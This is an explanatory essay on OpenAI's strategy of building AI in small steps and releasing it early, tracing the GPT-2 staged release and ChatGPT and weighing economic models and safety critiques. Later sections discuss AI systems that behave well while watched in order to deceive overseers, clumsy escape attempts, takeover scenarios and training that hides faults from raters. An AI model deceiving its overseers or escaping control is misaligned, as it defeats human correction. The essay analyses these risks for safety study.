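# Building AGI in Steps and Releasing It Early: Safety Arguments, Commitments and Criticisms

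## What are incremental development and early deployment?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of several companies trying to build AGI, holds that the safest approach is to combine incremental development with early deployment. Incremental development means building successive systems, each only somewhat more capable than the last. Early deployment means putting each system into real use soon after building it, instead of holding it back until a much stronger one exists. OpenAI calls the combination iterative deployment, which means releasing a system to the public, observing how people use it, correcting what goes wrong, and then releasing a stronger one.

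AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI alone has used several, and a system could meet one without meeting another. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 it wrote more loosely of systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* relays a report that, under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the system must also generate at least $100 billion in profit.

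A few more terms recur in the debate. Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Timelines are how long it will take to reach AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It can be slow or fast, and smooth or sudden. Timelines and takeoff are separate, though people often confuse them. AGI could arrive soon and then improve slowly, or arrive late and then improve very fast. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a frontier model from 2019 no longer counts as one.

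### Two separate choices

A developer can decide how large a step to take in building its next system without deciding how soon to let other people use it, and vice versa.

| | Released soon after completion | Kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Iterative deployment: the public gets each modest advance while it is new | The developer builds and uses a series of modestly better systems, and outsiders get none of them |
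| Large steps | A much stronger system reaches the public with no intermediate version before it | The developer works in private until it has something close to AGI |

The case in the top right-hand cell is a real possibility. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, then in limited internal use, that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI carried out this whole cycle of observing and correcting without involving the public. It also called this private use a "deployment", so the word alone does not make clear whether anyone outside the company has used a model. "Internal deployment" is a clearer name for a developer's use of a model in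 its own practical work. "General release" means making a model available to the public or to any paying customer.

Step size and release timing are separate decisions, but they interact. If a company improves a model ten times privately and releases only the tenth version, the public sees one large change even though the company's engineers saw ten smaller ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI could always work that way, since some of its new systems might differ a great deal from earlier ones.

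The release side of the table is also cruder than practice. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted AI systems into six levels of access:

- fully closed, with nothing available outside the developer;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's own website or app;
- access through a programming interface, which lets outside software send requests to the model;
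- downloadable, so that users can run the model on their own machines;
- fully open, with the training data and other components included.

DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen were fully closed when the companies announced them, meaning nobody outside could use them. Solaiman found that large companies had become more closed after 2019, the year of OpenAI's still-disputed decision about how to release GPT-2.

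### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI's Charter contains half of the later strategy, which is to work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. OpenAI argued that this was necessary because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to steer AGI's effects on society. It also expected AI to have broad effects before AGI arrived. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), a news report from that April, described the company as "all-in on AGI". But the Charter has no principle of early release. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less of its research over time.

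Ten months later the company acted on that expectation. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a system trained to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt with about a page of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

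OpenAI withheld the large version and published a much smaller one because it was concerned about misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the concerns that people might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

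In May 2019 the company gave its approach a name, "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with a chance to assess the effects after each stage. Four versions came out over nine months. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later restated them.)

| Parameters | Public release | Who could use the larger versions at that point |
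|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Nobody outside, apart from a few news outlets with a limited demonstration |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Partners in AI and security research |
| 774 million | August 2019 | Research partners, including four organisations studying misuse, bias and detection |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | No larger version remained |

In an August follow-up report, OpenAI described research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. In one group, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones, though a person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI estimated that software for detecting machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful in practice, but existing methods reached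 only the low to mid 90s. By then, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, so the time it had hoped to give society to prepare was already shrinking.

By November the Cornell team had asked people to rate the credibility of text from several sizes of the model. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI still released the full model. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it gave the small gain in credibility over the 774-million version as one of its reasons. This is a clear example of incremental reasoning, in which a developer judges each release by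 how much it adds to the one already out. The limit of this approach is that a series of increases that each look small can still add up to a large one.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford, later described the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models. Nolan recounts that many academics in 2019 called the stated dangers overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

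The episode also shows that a company can build a model in one large step and still release it in several small ones. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor and more than ten times the training data. OpenAI already had the largest version when it published the smallest, which was the first of four releases.

### From selected customers to the general public

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020. Instead of releasing the weights, it kept the model on its own servers and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, small firms could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, which would be impossible once the weights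 had been downloaded. At first only approved customers had access, and OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live.

OpenAI then widened access to its models. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). In 2022 it opened its image generator, DALL·E 2, first to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and later that year to anyone who signed up (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote that deploying models had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and recommended starting with a small user base.

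OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in the company's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful systems. The engineering advance was modest, since ChatGPT was closely related to InstructGPT, which was already on sale, and was built on a model series that had finished training early that year. But it widened public access enormously, which the company did not expect. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest staff bet on the number of users in the first week was 100,000, and the service passed a million in five days. The release affected rival companies at least as much as it affected public access.

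Three months later, in February 2023, OpenAI set out its reasoning in full in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes are still fairly low. Deploying weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right". The company also thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. It made several safety promises and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

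### The "discontinuous" and the "continuous" world

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) supports the strategy by contrasting two views of how AGI might arrive.

In a "discontinuous" world, AI goes from solving toy problems to changing the world at a single moment. Systems built before then are too unlike AGI to teach developers much about it, so developers can only practice by treating today's harmless systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it once thought this way and had therefore held back GPT-2, with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power.

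In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Each system resembles the next, so developers make the next one safe by learning from the present one, which requires letting people use it. Withholding a model therefore has a safety downside, because developers miss those lessons. OpenAI wrote that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that people in the field had judged the release of ChatGPT according to which of the two worlds they expected.

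OpenAI had already described the first AGI as part of a continuum in 2023, in almost the same words. In 2025 it added the claim that its earlier caution had come from a mistaken view of how AGI would arrive. The argument requires both that progress be smooth and that lessons from one system carry over to the next. In the same 2025 text, OpenAI partly concedes that these lessons may not fully carry over, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

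Some readers also reject the claim that progress is smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several releases that plausibly were jumps. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of the day, but worried that precautions that worked on one later model may fail on the next, even if AGI never arrives in a single leap.

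### Brundage's objection

The sharpest reply to the 2025 text came from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped write the May 2019 update on GPT-2 and was the first-named author of the 2022 post on the lessons of deployment. Brundage did not oppose releasing models and praised most of the 2025 text but, as Nolan reported that March, complained that the company was rewriting the history of GPT-2.

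The objection is partly factual. According to Brundage, the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it had learned at each one. Brundage added that none of this had rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

The documents mostly support Brundage. The reasons OpenAI published in 2019 were about fake news and spam, not a sudden AGI. A year before the dispute, OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had learned the benefits of iterative deployment from GPT-2's staged release, and later from GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The February 2019 announcement counts slightly against Brundage, because OpenAI said only that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the matter again in six months. It began to talk of stages in May. Some staff may also have privately expected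 a leap, and this may have influenced the decision, though Brundage was there and denied it.

The other part of the objection concerns what a developer must show before a release. Brundage read the 2025 passage as setting up a burden of proof under which worries count as alarmist and developers should hold back only if there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. In 2019 the burden was closer to the reverse, because OpenAI held each larger version of GPT-2 until it had some evidence that releasing it would be tolerable. If the lesson of GPT-2 is that waiting was a mistake, whoever wants to delay a release must first prove the danger.

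That reading goes further than the 2025 text, which does not state such a rule. OpenAI says there that a future model's risks may become unacceptable, in which case it would keep the model in controlled settings or limit it to trusted users. But the GPT-2 passage does use a harmless outcome to suggest that the caution was excessive, which is a weak inference. Mowshowitz argued that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of releasing in stages was to find out whether they were justified while it was still possible to stop. For GPT-2, stopping could only mean not releasing the next larger version, since nobody could recall the weights already published.

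Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, does not defend the decision in Brundage's terms. Looking back in 2024, in remarks quoted by Willison, he saw a big problem with using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread and growing capabilities of AI more systematically.

### Other courses open to a developer

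A developer that doubts the case for iterative deployment has several alternatives. It can release more than OpenAI does by publishing everything, including training data, as the research group behind the language model BLOOM did in Solaiman's account. It can choose restricted release, giving access only to selected users. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did this at first with its Sol model in June 2026, after the US government reportedly asked it to stagger the launch. It can keep the AI to itself and release only the tools or technologies that the AI has helped to develop, an option that OpenAI lists for models too risky to share. It can limit a model to internal deployment. It can try pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported, for example, that OpenAI paused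 parts of its work on a new model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. Or it can halt and train no stronger model, either alone or under an agreement that also binds its rivals.

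## Why would releasing one system early make the next one safer?

The case for early release combines several arguments. The developer learns about faults its tests missed and misuse it had not foreseen. People and institutions adapt, lawmakers can respond to a real system, and access spreads beyond a few companies. These arguments depend on different assumptions, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

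### What each mechanism needs

The core of the argument about faults is that users put a system in many situations its testers did not think to check. OpenAI added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". A release makes the next system safer in this way only if a fault shows up in ordinary use, somebody notices it, the developer can fix it, and the lesson carries over to the next system. None of this strictly requires a public release. OpenAI's staff, for example, caught unwanted behaviour in a long-running model in 2026 while using it privately. But public use is more varied, since the employees of an AI company use a model for a fairly narrow range of work.

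Misuse is harder to test for before release. A company can pay people to attack its model, but they have to guess what a fraudster or a propagandist would find worth the trouble. After release, the developer can learn what real fraudsters do if it can observe them. It can do so while the model runs on its own servers, but mostly not once people have downloaded the weights. What it learns will help protect the next system only if people abuse that system in similar ways, which they may not if it has a new ability. For example, a record of how people abused a model that could not find security holes in software is a poor guide to how they will abuse one that can.

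Adaptation differs from both because it does not require the developer to learn anything. Schools can change how they set exams after a term of chatbot essays, and a bank that has encountered cloned voices can stop accepting voices as proof of identity. This kind of adjustment was central to OpenAI's 2023 case for a gradual transition. People can adapt only if they can use the system or at least see its effects, so internal deployment contributes almost nothing, however small the developer's steps. Adaptation also takes time. If schools need two years to adjust and a new frontier model arrives every few months, they will always be adjusting to a model that no longer matters much.

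Legislatures are slower still, and early releases may also mislead them. Laws written in response to real events rest on better evidence than laws based on forecasts, but that evidence is about existing systems. After a long run of mostly harmless releases, lawmakers may conclude that later ones will be harmless too, which would be a mistake if danger grows with capability.

OpenAI expected wide access to produce more and better research, decentralise power, and bring in ideas from a broader set of people. This depends on the people with access doing more to protect than to harm, and on the released model being reasonably close to the best one the company keeps for itself. Some critics accept this argument for today's models but reject it for AGI. They argue that if a system could give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else, releasing it widely would be more like arming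 the whole population than sharing a useful tool.

### Smooth, slow and similar

Lessons from one system make the next one safer only to the extent that the two are alike. OpenAI supports the premise that successive systems are alike by saying that AI progress is continuous. But "continuous" can mean at least three things, and the argument holds only if progress is continuous in all of these senses.

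Progress might be *smooth*, with no sudden jumps. It might be *slow*, so that people have time to learn from one system before the next arrives. Or successive systems might be *similar*, so that they fail in the same ways and respond to the same fixes. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) accuses OpenAI of conflating the first two. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and represents only its author's views. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it stays on the trend suggested by past data. But OpenAI also expects AGI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and expects this transformation to start within a few years. The response argues that accurately predicting an upheaval does nothing to make it manageable.

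The complaint is partly fair, because progress can be smooth relative to computing power and still happen too fast for anyone to learn much from each step. But OpenAI has never quite claimed otherwise. In 2023 it wrote that it expected the final stages of the transition to happen quickly even after a slow start, and that coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures would probably be important. This suggests that iterative deployment was a plan for the slow stages, and that developers would also need to slow down during the fast ones.

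The best defence of the claim that successive systems will be similar comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano argued that developers keep training systems as they become more capable, so they can check and correct them at every level. Nobody, he said, is proposing to align a weak system and then hope that its good behaviour survives a leap to great intelligence. He also thought that AI would get gradually better at improving itself, with no single threshold at which everything changes. But he expected AI to take only years, possibly months, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition.

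### An illustrative calculation

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on similarity. They are illustrative and not estimates of anything.

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the developer's tests find such a flaw half the time. A flaw the tests miss does 1 unit of harm in small-scale use and 100 units in large-scale use. Small-scale use exposes 90% of these missed flaws, and the developer then fixes them completely.

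The probability that a flaw exists and gets past the tests is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the developer goes straight to large-scale use, the expected harm is 0.15 × 100 = 15. If it makes a small release first, that release causes expected harm of 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, and the tenth of missed flaws that remain after it add 0.15 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.5 later. The total is 1.65, about a ninth of 15.

Suppose instead that the small release uses a weaker model, and that 80% of the flaws appear only in the stronger one. Users of the weaker model cannot find those flaws, which therefore cause an expected harm of 0.15 × 0.8 × 100 = 12. The other 20% add 0.33, for a total of about 12.3. The small release still helps, but most of its benefit is lost.

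Changing other assumptions does similar damage:

| What changes | Expected harm with no small release | Expected harm with a small release first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every flaw is already present, and users expose 90% of those that tests missed | 15 | 1.65 |
| 80% of flaws appear only in the stronger system | 15 | 12.33 |
| Flaws are hard to see, and users expose only 20% of them | 15 | 12.15 |
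| A failure in small-scale use does harm of 90 instead of 1 | 15 | 15 |

In general, the small release reduces harm by 0.15 × s × (100d − h), where s is the share of flaws already present in the weaker system, d is the share of those flaws that show up in use, and h is the harm from a flaw at small scale. Each of these three variables corresponds to a way trial and error can fail.

The formula makes the small release look safer than it is in one respect, because it holds testing constant. A developer with a good record of releases may trust that record and test less. If 80% of flaws appear only in the stronger system, the benefit of the small release disappears once the share of flaws that tests catch falls from 50% to 39%. If every flaw is already present in the weaker system, a developer that makes the small release and stops testing has an expected harm of 3.3, which is still lower than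 that of a developer that tests but skips the small release. Complacency therefore does more harm when fewer lessons carry over to the stronger system. The calculation also leaves out any effect of the release on rival developers.

### When waiting teaches, and when only use does

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Two models lead to nearly opposite answers, almost entirely because they differ in one assumption about how people learn.

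Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models once they are in use, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

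The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster will come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, then μ falls according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ) until a disaster arrives. A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current chance of disaster times the chance of being stuck with the technology times the long-run loss from being stuck. Because μ keeps falling and the new technology's advantage over the old one keeps growing, every sector eventually switches, starting with the least dangerous. Adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates.

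Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20%, an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability of one falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Their formula also implies that no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, or the first nine at the faster rate.

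A better technology should take longer to spread, for two reasons. Faster improvement makes the eventual damage larger, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years of delay matter comparatively little. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the harm is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement means more adoption. In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt first.

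Acemoglu and Lensman assume in this model that evidence of disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so people learn simply by waiting. They defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning and so justify experiments.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that learning about harms depends on use, unlike "lab learning", his term for learning that happens regardless of use. His model has two periods, and harm can be discovered in the first only if people are using the AI. Full adoption reveals it for certain, while a trial covering 10% of possible uses has a 10% chance of revealing it.

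Take a benefit of 1 and a possible damage of 4 per unit of use, with the second period counting for 90% as much as the first (illustrative figures, not his). A planner who could learn nothing should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If use reveals harm and society can reverse course, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the planner accepts an expected loss now in exchange for knowing what to do later. (Harm is still less likely than not, but it would be large enough to outweigh the probable gain.) If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on where the planner starts. At a 20% probability of harm, the planner should adopt in about 69% of possible uses instead of all of them. At 26%, the planner should adopt in about 47% instead of none. (These figures follow from the payoffs Gans sets out. Two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips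 that shift the exact thresholds but leave the argument intact.)

His results, compared with a world in which nobody can learn, come out as follows:

| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile already; possibly faster if it does not |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile already; otherwise no change |

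Gans thinks learning about a technology in the lab works when conditions are stable enough for the lab to match the world, as with drugs or building materials, but works badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI might demotivate students at first and later give them new ways of learning, and researchers would not see both effects in a lab. His argument is plausible for the harms he considers, which are lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. He treats catastrophic risk from AGI as a separate concern.

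The Gans model only partly supports iterative deployment, because it is about one technology with one unknown property. What people learn in the first period applies fully in the second because the AI hasn't changed. The Acemoglu and Lensman model makes a similar assumption, since it counts years without a disaster as evidence about the technology however capable it becomes. Neither model includes a weaker system followed by a stronger one with its own faults, so neither shows whether releasing GPT-3 made GPT-4 safer. They show that using a technology can be worth the risks when both use is the only way to learn and people can act on what they learn.

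The best choice also depends on how much people learn from a small trial. The Gans model assumes they learn little, so when adoption is reversible, the best choice is all or nothing. If a small trial exposes most problems, as in the calculation above, it is better than full adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Gans recommended more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) base a rule on such trials. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a controlled experiment, then uses the experiment's results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

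*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by use and learning by waiting. In the model, a firm can scale a technology up but never down, and it cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator works out the scaling path it would choose itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go beyond it. The firm may go slower if it has private reasons for caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this rule gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm privately knows. They also showed that, among rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. The rule is a kind of incrementalism in which the regulator, rather than the developer, is in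 charge of the increments. Its weakness is that the regulator needs a reasonable idea of how scale, time and danger relate, which nobody has for AGI.

### Faults that correction hides

The most systematic criticism of trial and error is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He argues that if people can see what goes wrong with AI and fix it, humanity probably survives anyway, so researchers who want to improve the odds should concentrate on cases where that process breaks down. This doesn't show that such cases are likely, but Wentworth also argues that they are. The most ordinary of his reasons is that organisations hide their problems.

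Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and the customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, has the same effect. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This removes some faults, but it doesn't penalize faults that the raters overlook, so those that survive are disproportionately ones people fail to notice. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful.

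If he is right, repeated correction can make later failures harder to foresee. A company that releases a model, collects complaints and trains until the complaints stop would see its record improve even if the model had not improved. The third row of the table above shows this case, where users expose only 20% of the flaws and most of the benefit disappears.

Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations hide problems all the time without killing everyone, and answers that twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. A better objection is that the damage depends on how the developer corrects faults. It can look for the cause of a fault instead of penalising the symptom, and it can keep some of its checks out of training so that the model never learns to satisfy them. Wentworth's complaint is about organisations that don't look for causes and train away whatever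 problems they can see. The dispute is therefore partly about how companies behave under commercial pressure, which a theoretical argument cannot settle.

Another of his cases is harder to answer. Somebody asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. The design works, and its owner publishes the plans. The generator can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask about that. Wide use would eventually expose the fault, but only when someone built the bomb, and by then the plans would be everywhere. Responding to a similar worry of Yudkowsky's, Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. That is true when the checker knows which property to check, but nobody knew to check for this one, and a small trial among well-behaved users would not have revealed it.

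### Systems that behave well while weak or watched

A system might also behave well while people are learning from it and badly afterwards. It might do so deliberately, because it recognises that it is being observed and that its developer would change it if it misbehaved. Or it might lack the ability to do harm until it is stronger. In both cases, an accurate record of the weaker system's behaviour would mislead people about how the stronger one will behave.

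Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop this in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs will do anything unambiguously alarming while still too weak to be dangerous. An AI that is a tenth of the way to being able to destroy the world does not destroy a tenth of it. They also predict that people will get used to whatever warnings do appear. An AI's first clumsy attempt to escape would be news, a slightly better attempt would not, and by the time one succeeded nobody would be paying attention. They call this the Lemoine effect. (Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.)

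Habituation is an objection to the claim that gradual release helps society adapt. Small steps give people time to react, but they also mean that no single step looks like a reason to react. We can't tell from the mechanism alone which effect will be stronger.

Christiano has the best reply on deception. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first time they build a system that could take control if it were misaligned, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can deliberately create weaker systems that behave well in order to deceive their overseers, then study how to detect and prevent such deception. He also doubts that AIs will conceal their abilities for long, because developers keep training them to do impressive things and training works against any system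 that holds back. Before developers build a system capable of some dangerous feat, they will have built one capable of something slightly less impressive.

Events so far support Christiano on the narrow point that weaker systems give at least some warning. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models. OpenAI also acknowledges that progress in safety may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Warning signs may therefore become harder to detect when they matter most.

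Most of the feedback Christiano has in mind, however, comes from research rather than products. This research includes building small-scale models of alignment failures and trying to understand what happens inside a network. He thinks it will probably be possible to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so customers will not force companies to solve it until it is too late. A company whose chatbot satisfies its users may learn only that they are satisfied. He wrote that for some of the largest questions, people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of trial and error.

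### A first failure that nobody can undo

Learning by trial and error requires that people can try again after a failure. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the most capable people) compares building such a system to launching a space probe. Engineers can sometimes send a probe a software update, but many errors can't be fixed that way, and nobody can go out to repair it. Extreme preparation makes success possible but not certain. Space engineers can still use what they learn from one mission to build the next. The claim about superintelligence is stronger, because a misaligned system that took control would leave nobody free to try again.

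On this view, developers may learn a great deal from a weaker AI that attempts a takeover and fails, but they still will not have dealt with one strong enough to succeed. Continuous deployment would not make the change gradual if it comes from the AI crossing a threshold rather than from the developer's release schedule. In the calculation, this is the case in which a small-scale failure is nearly as harmful as a large one. If the harm from the small-scale failure is 90, the trial release has no net benefit, and above 90 it makes matters worse.

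The strongest reply denies that there will be any such event. If capabilities rise gradually across many systems, no single AI goes from being a laboratory project to controlling the world. People hand over responsibilities a little at a time, and at each stage they can observe what goes wrong and repair it in the next version. No one release then has to be perfect. On this view the demand for a flawless first attempt comes entirely from the assumption of a sudden takeoff, and falls with it. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Lawfare likewise counts what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three open questions on which their conclusion depends. (The other two are how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.)

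This reply works against the objection that a single system could suddenly seize power. It is less successful against a weaker version, that there may be a point of no return even if no single system is responsible for it. A company or government can become too dependent on AI to remove it, long before anything that anyone would call a takeover. Failure could also be sudden even if development is gradual. Christiano expects AI to improve step by step, but still thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

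In 2025, OpenAI responded to uncertainty about which of these pictures is right by proposing to "treat safety as a science" and learn from deployment as well as from theory. The MIRI response objects that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that may kill everyone, and that existing observations already support some predictions. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that, and that the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to proceed. This is a good objection to building superintelligence under uncertainty. It has much less bearing on whether to release a model that plainly cannot take over anything, and most of the models OpenAI has released could not.

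The sharpest disagreement is over OpenAI's hope that increasingly intelligent AI will help align its successors, which the company says is not yet proven. The plan requires AI to become useful for alignment research before it can cause a catastrophe. The MIRI author says that nobody knows where those two thresholds lie, or whether they are meaningfully different. Christiano thinks useful help will probably come first, since AI that can generate ideas and spot flaws in them should speed up safety research along with everything else. Developers who build a series of modest systems will have better tools for the dangerous stage if he is right, but not if the thresholds coincide.

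*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, looks for middle ground. It considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations resembling its training, then work carefully towards one that accepts correction everywhere. It takes this possibility seriously but says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. Even in the hopeful version, the iteration happens under the developer's control with a system that already mostly cooperates, and public release is not obviously part of the process.

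### Harms too slow to trace

Gradual change does not protect against harms that build up slowly. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. No laboratory test of the fuel would have shown this harm. A test would have had to expose a large population for decades, as the fuel's widespread use in effect did.

AI could cause this sort of harm by being good at whatever people measure. Wentworth quotes an earlier essay by Christiano that distinguishes persuading someone from helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime from reducing crime. Trial and error works very well for persuading people and reducing reported crime, because success is quick to measure. As institutions hand more of their work to systems that pursue such measures, reported results could keep improving while people gradually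 understand and control less of what is happening. Everyone may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong. This worry, often called gradual disempowerment, undercuts the previous section's best reply, which was that the absence of a decisive event leaves room for correction. Without such an event, nothing prompts people to make the correction.

Defenders of early release can fairly answer that secrecy would not have revealed the harm from leaded petrol either. A harm that takes a whole society and many years to appear will not appear inside a company, and Gans is right that some effects exist only once people have rearranged their lives around a technology. But this supports a slow and uneven release more than an early and general one. Attributing a slow harm to AI takes time and a comparison, such as schools or regions that adopted the technology later. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's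 model, some side effects can become visible only after a technology has both reached a certain scale and been in use for long enough. A company that gives everyone a new model every few months reaches many people, but it replaces each model before the slow effects can appear and leaves no group of non-users to compare with.

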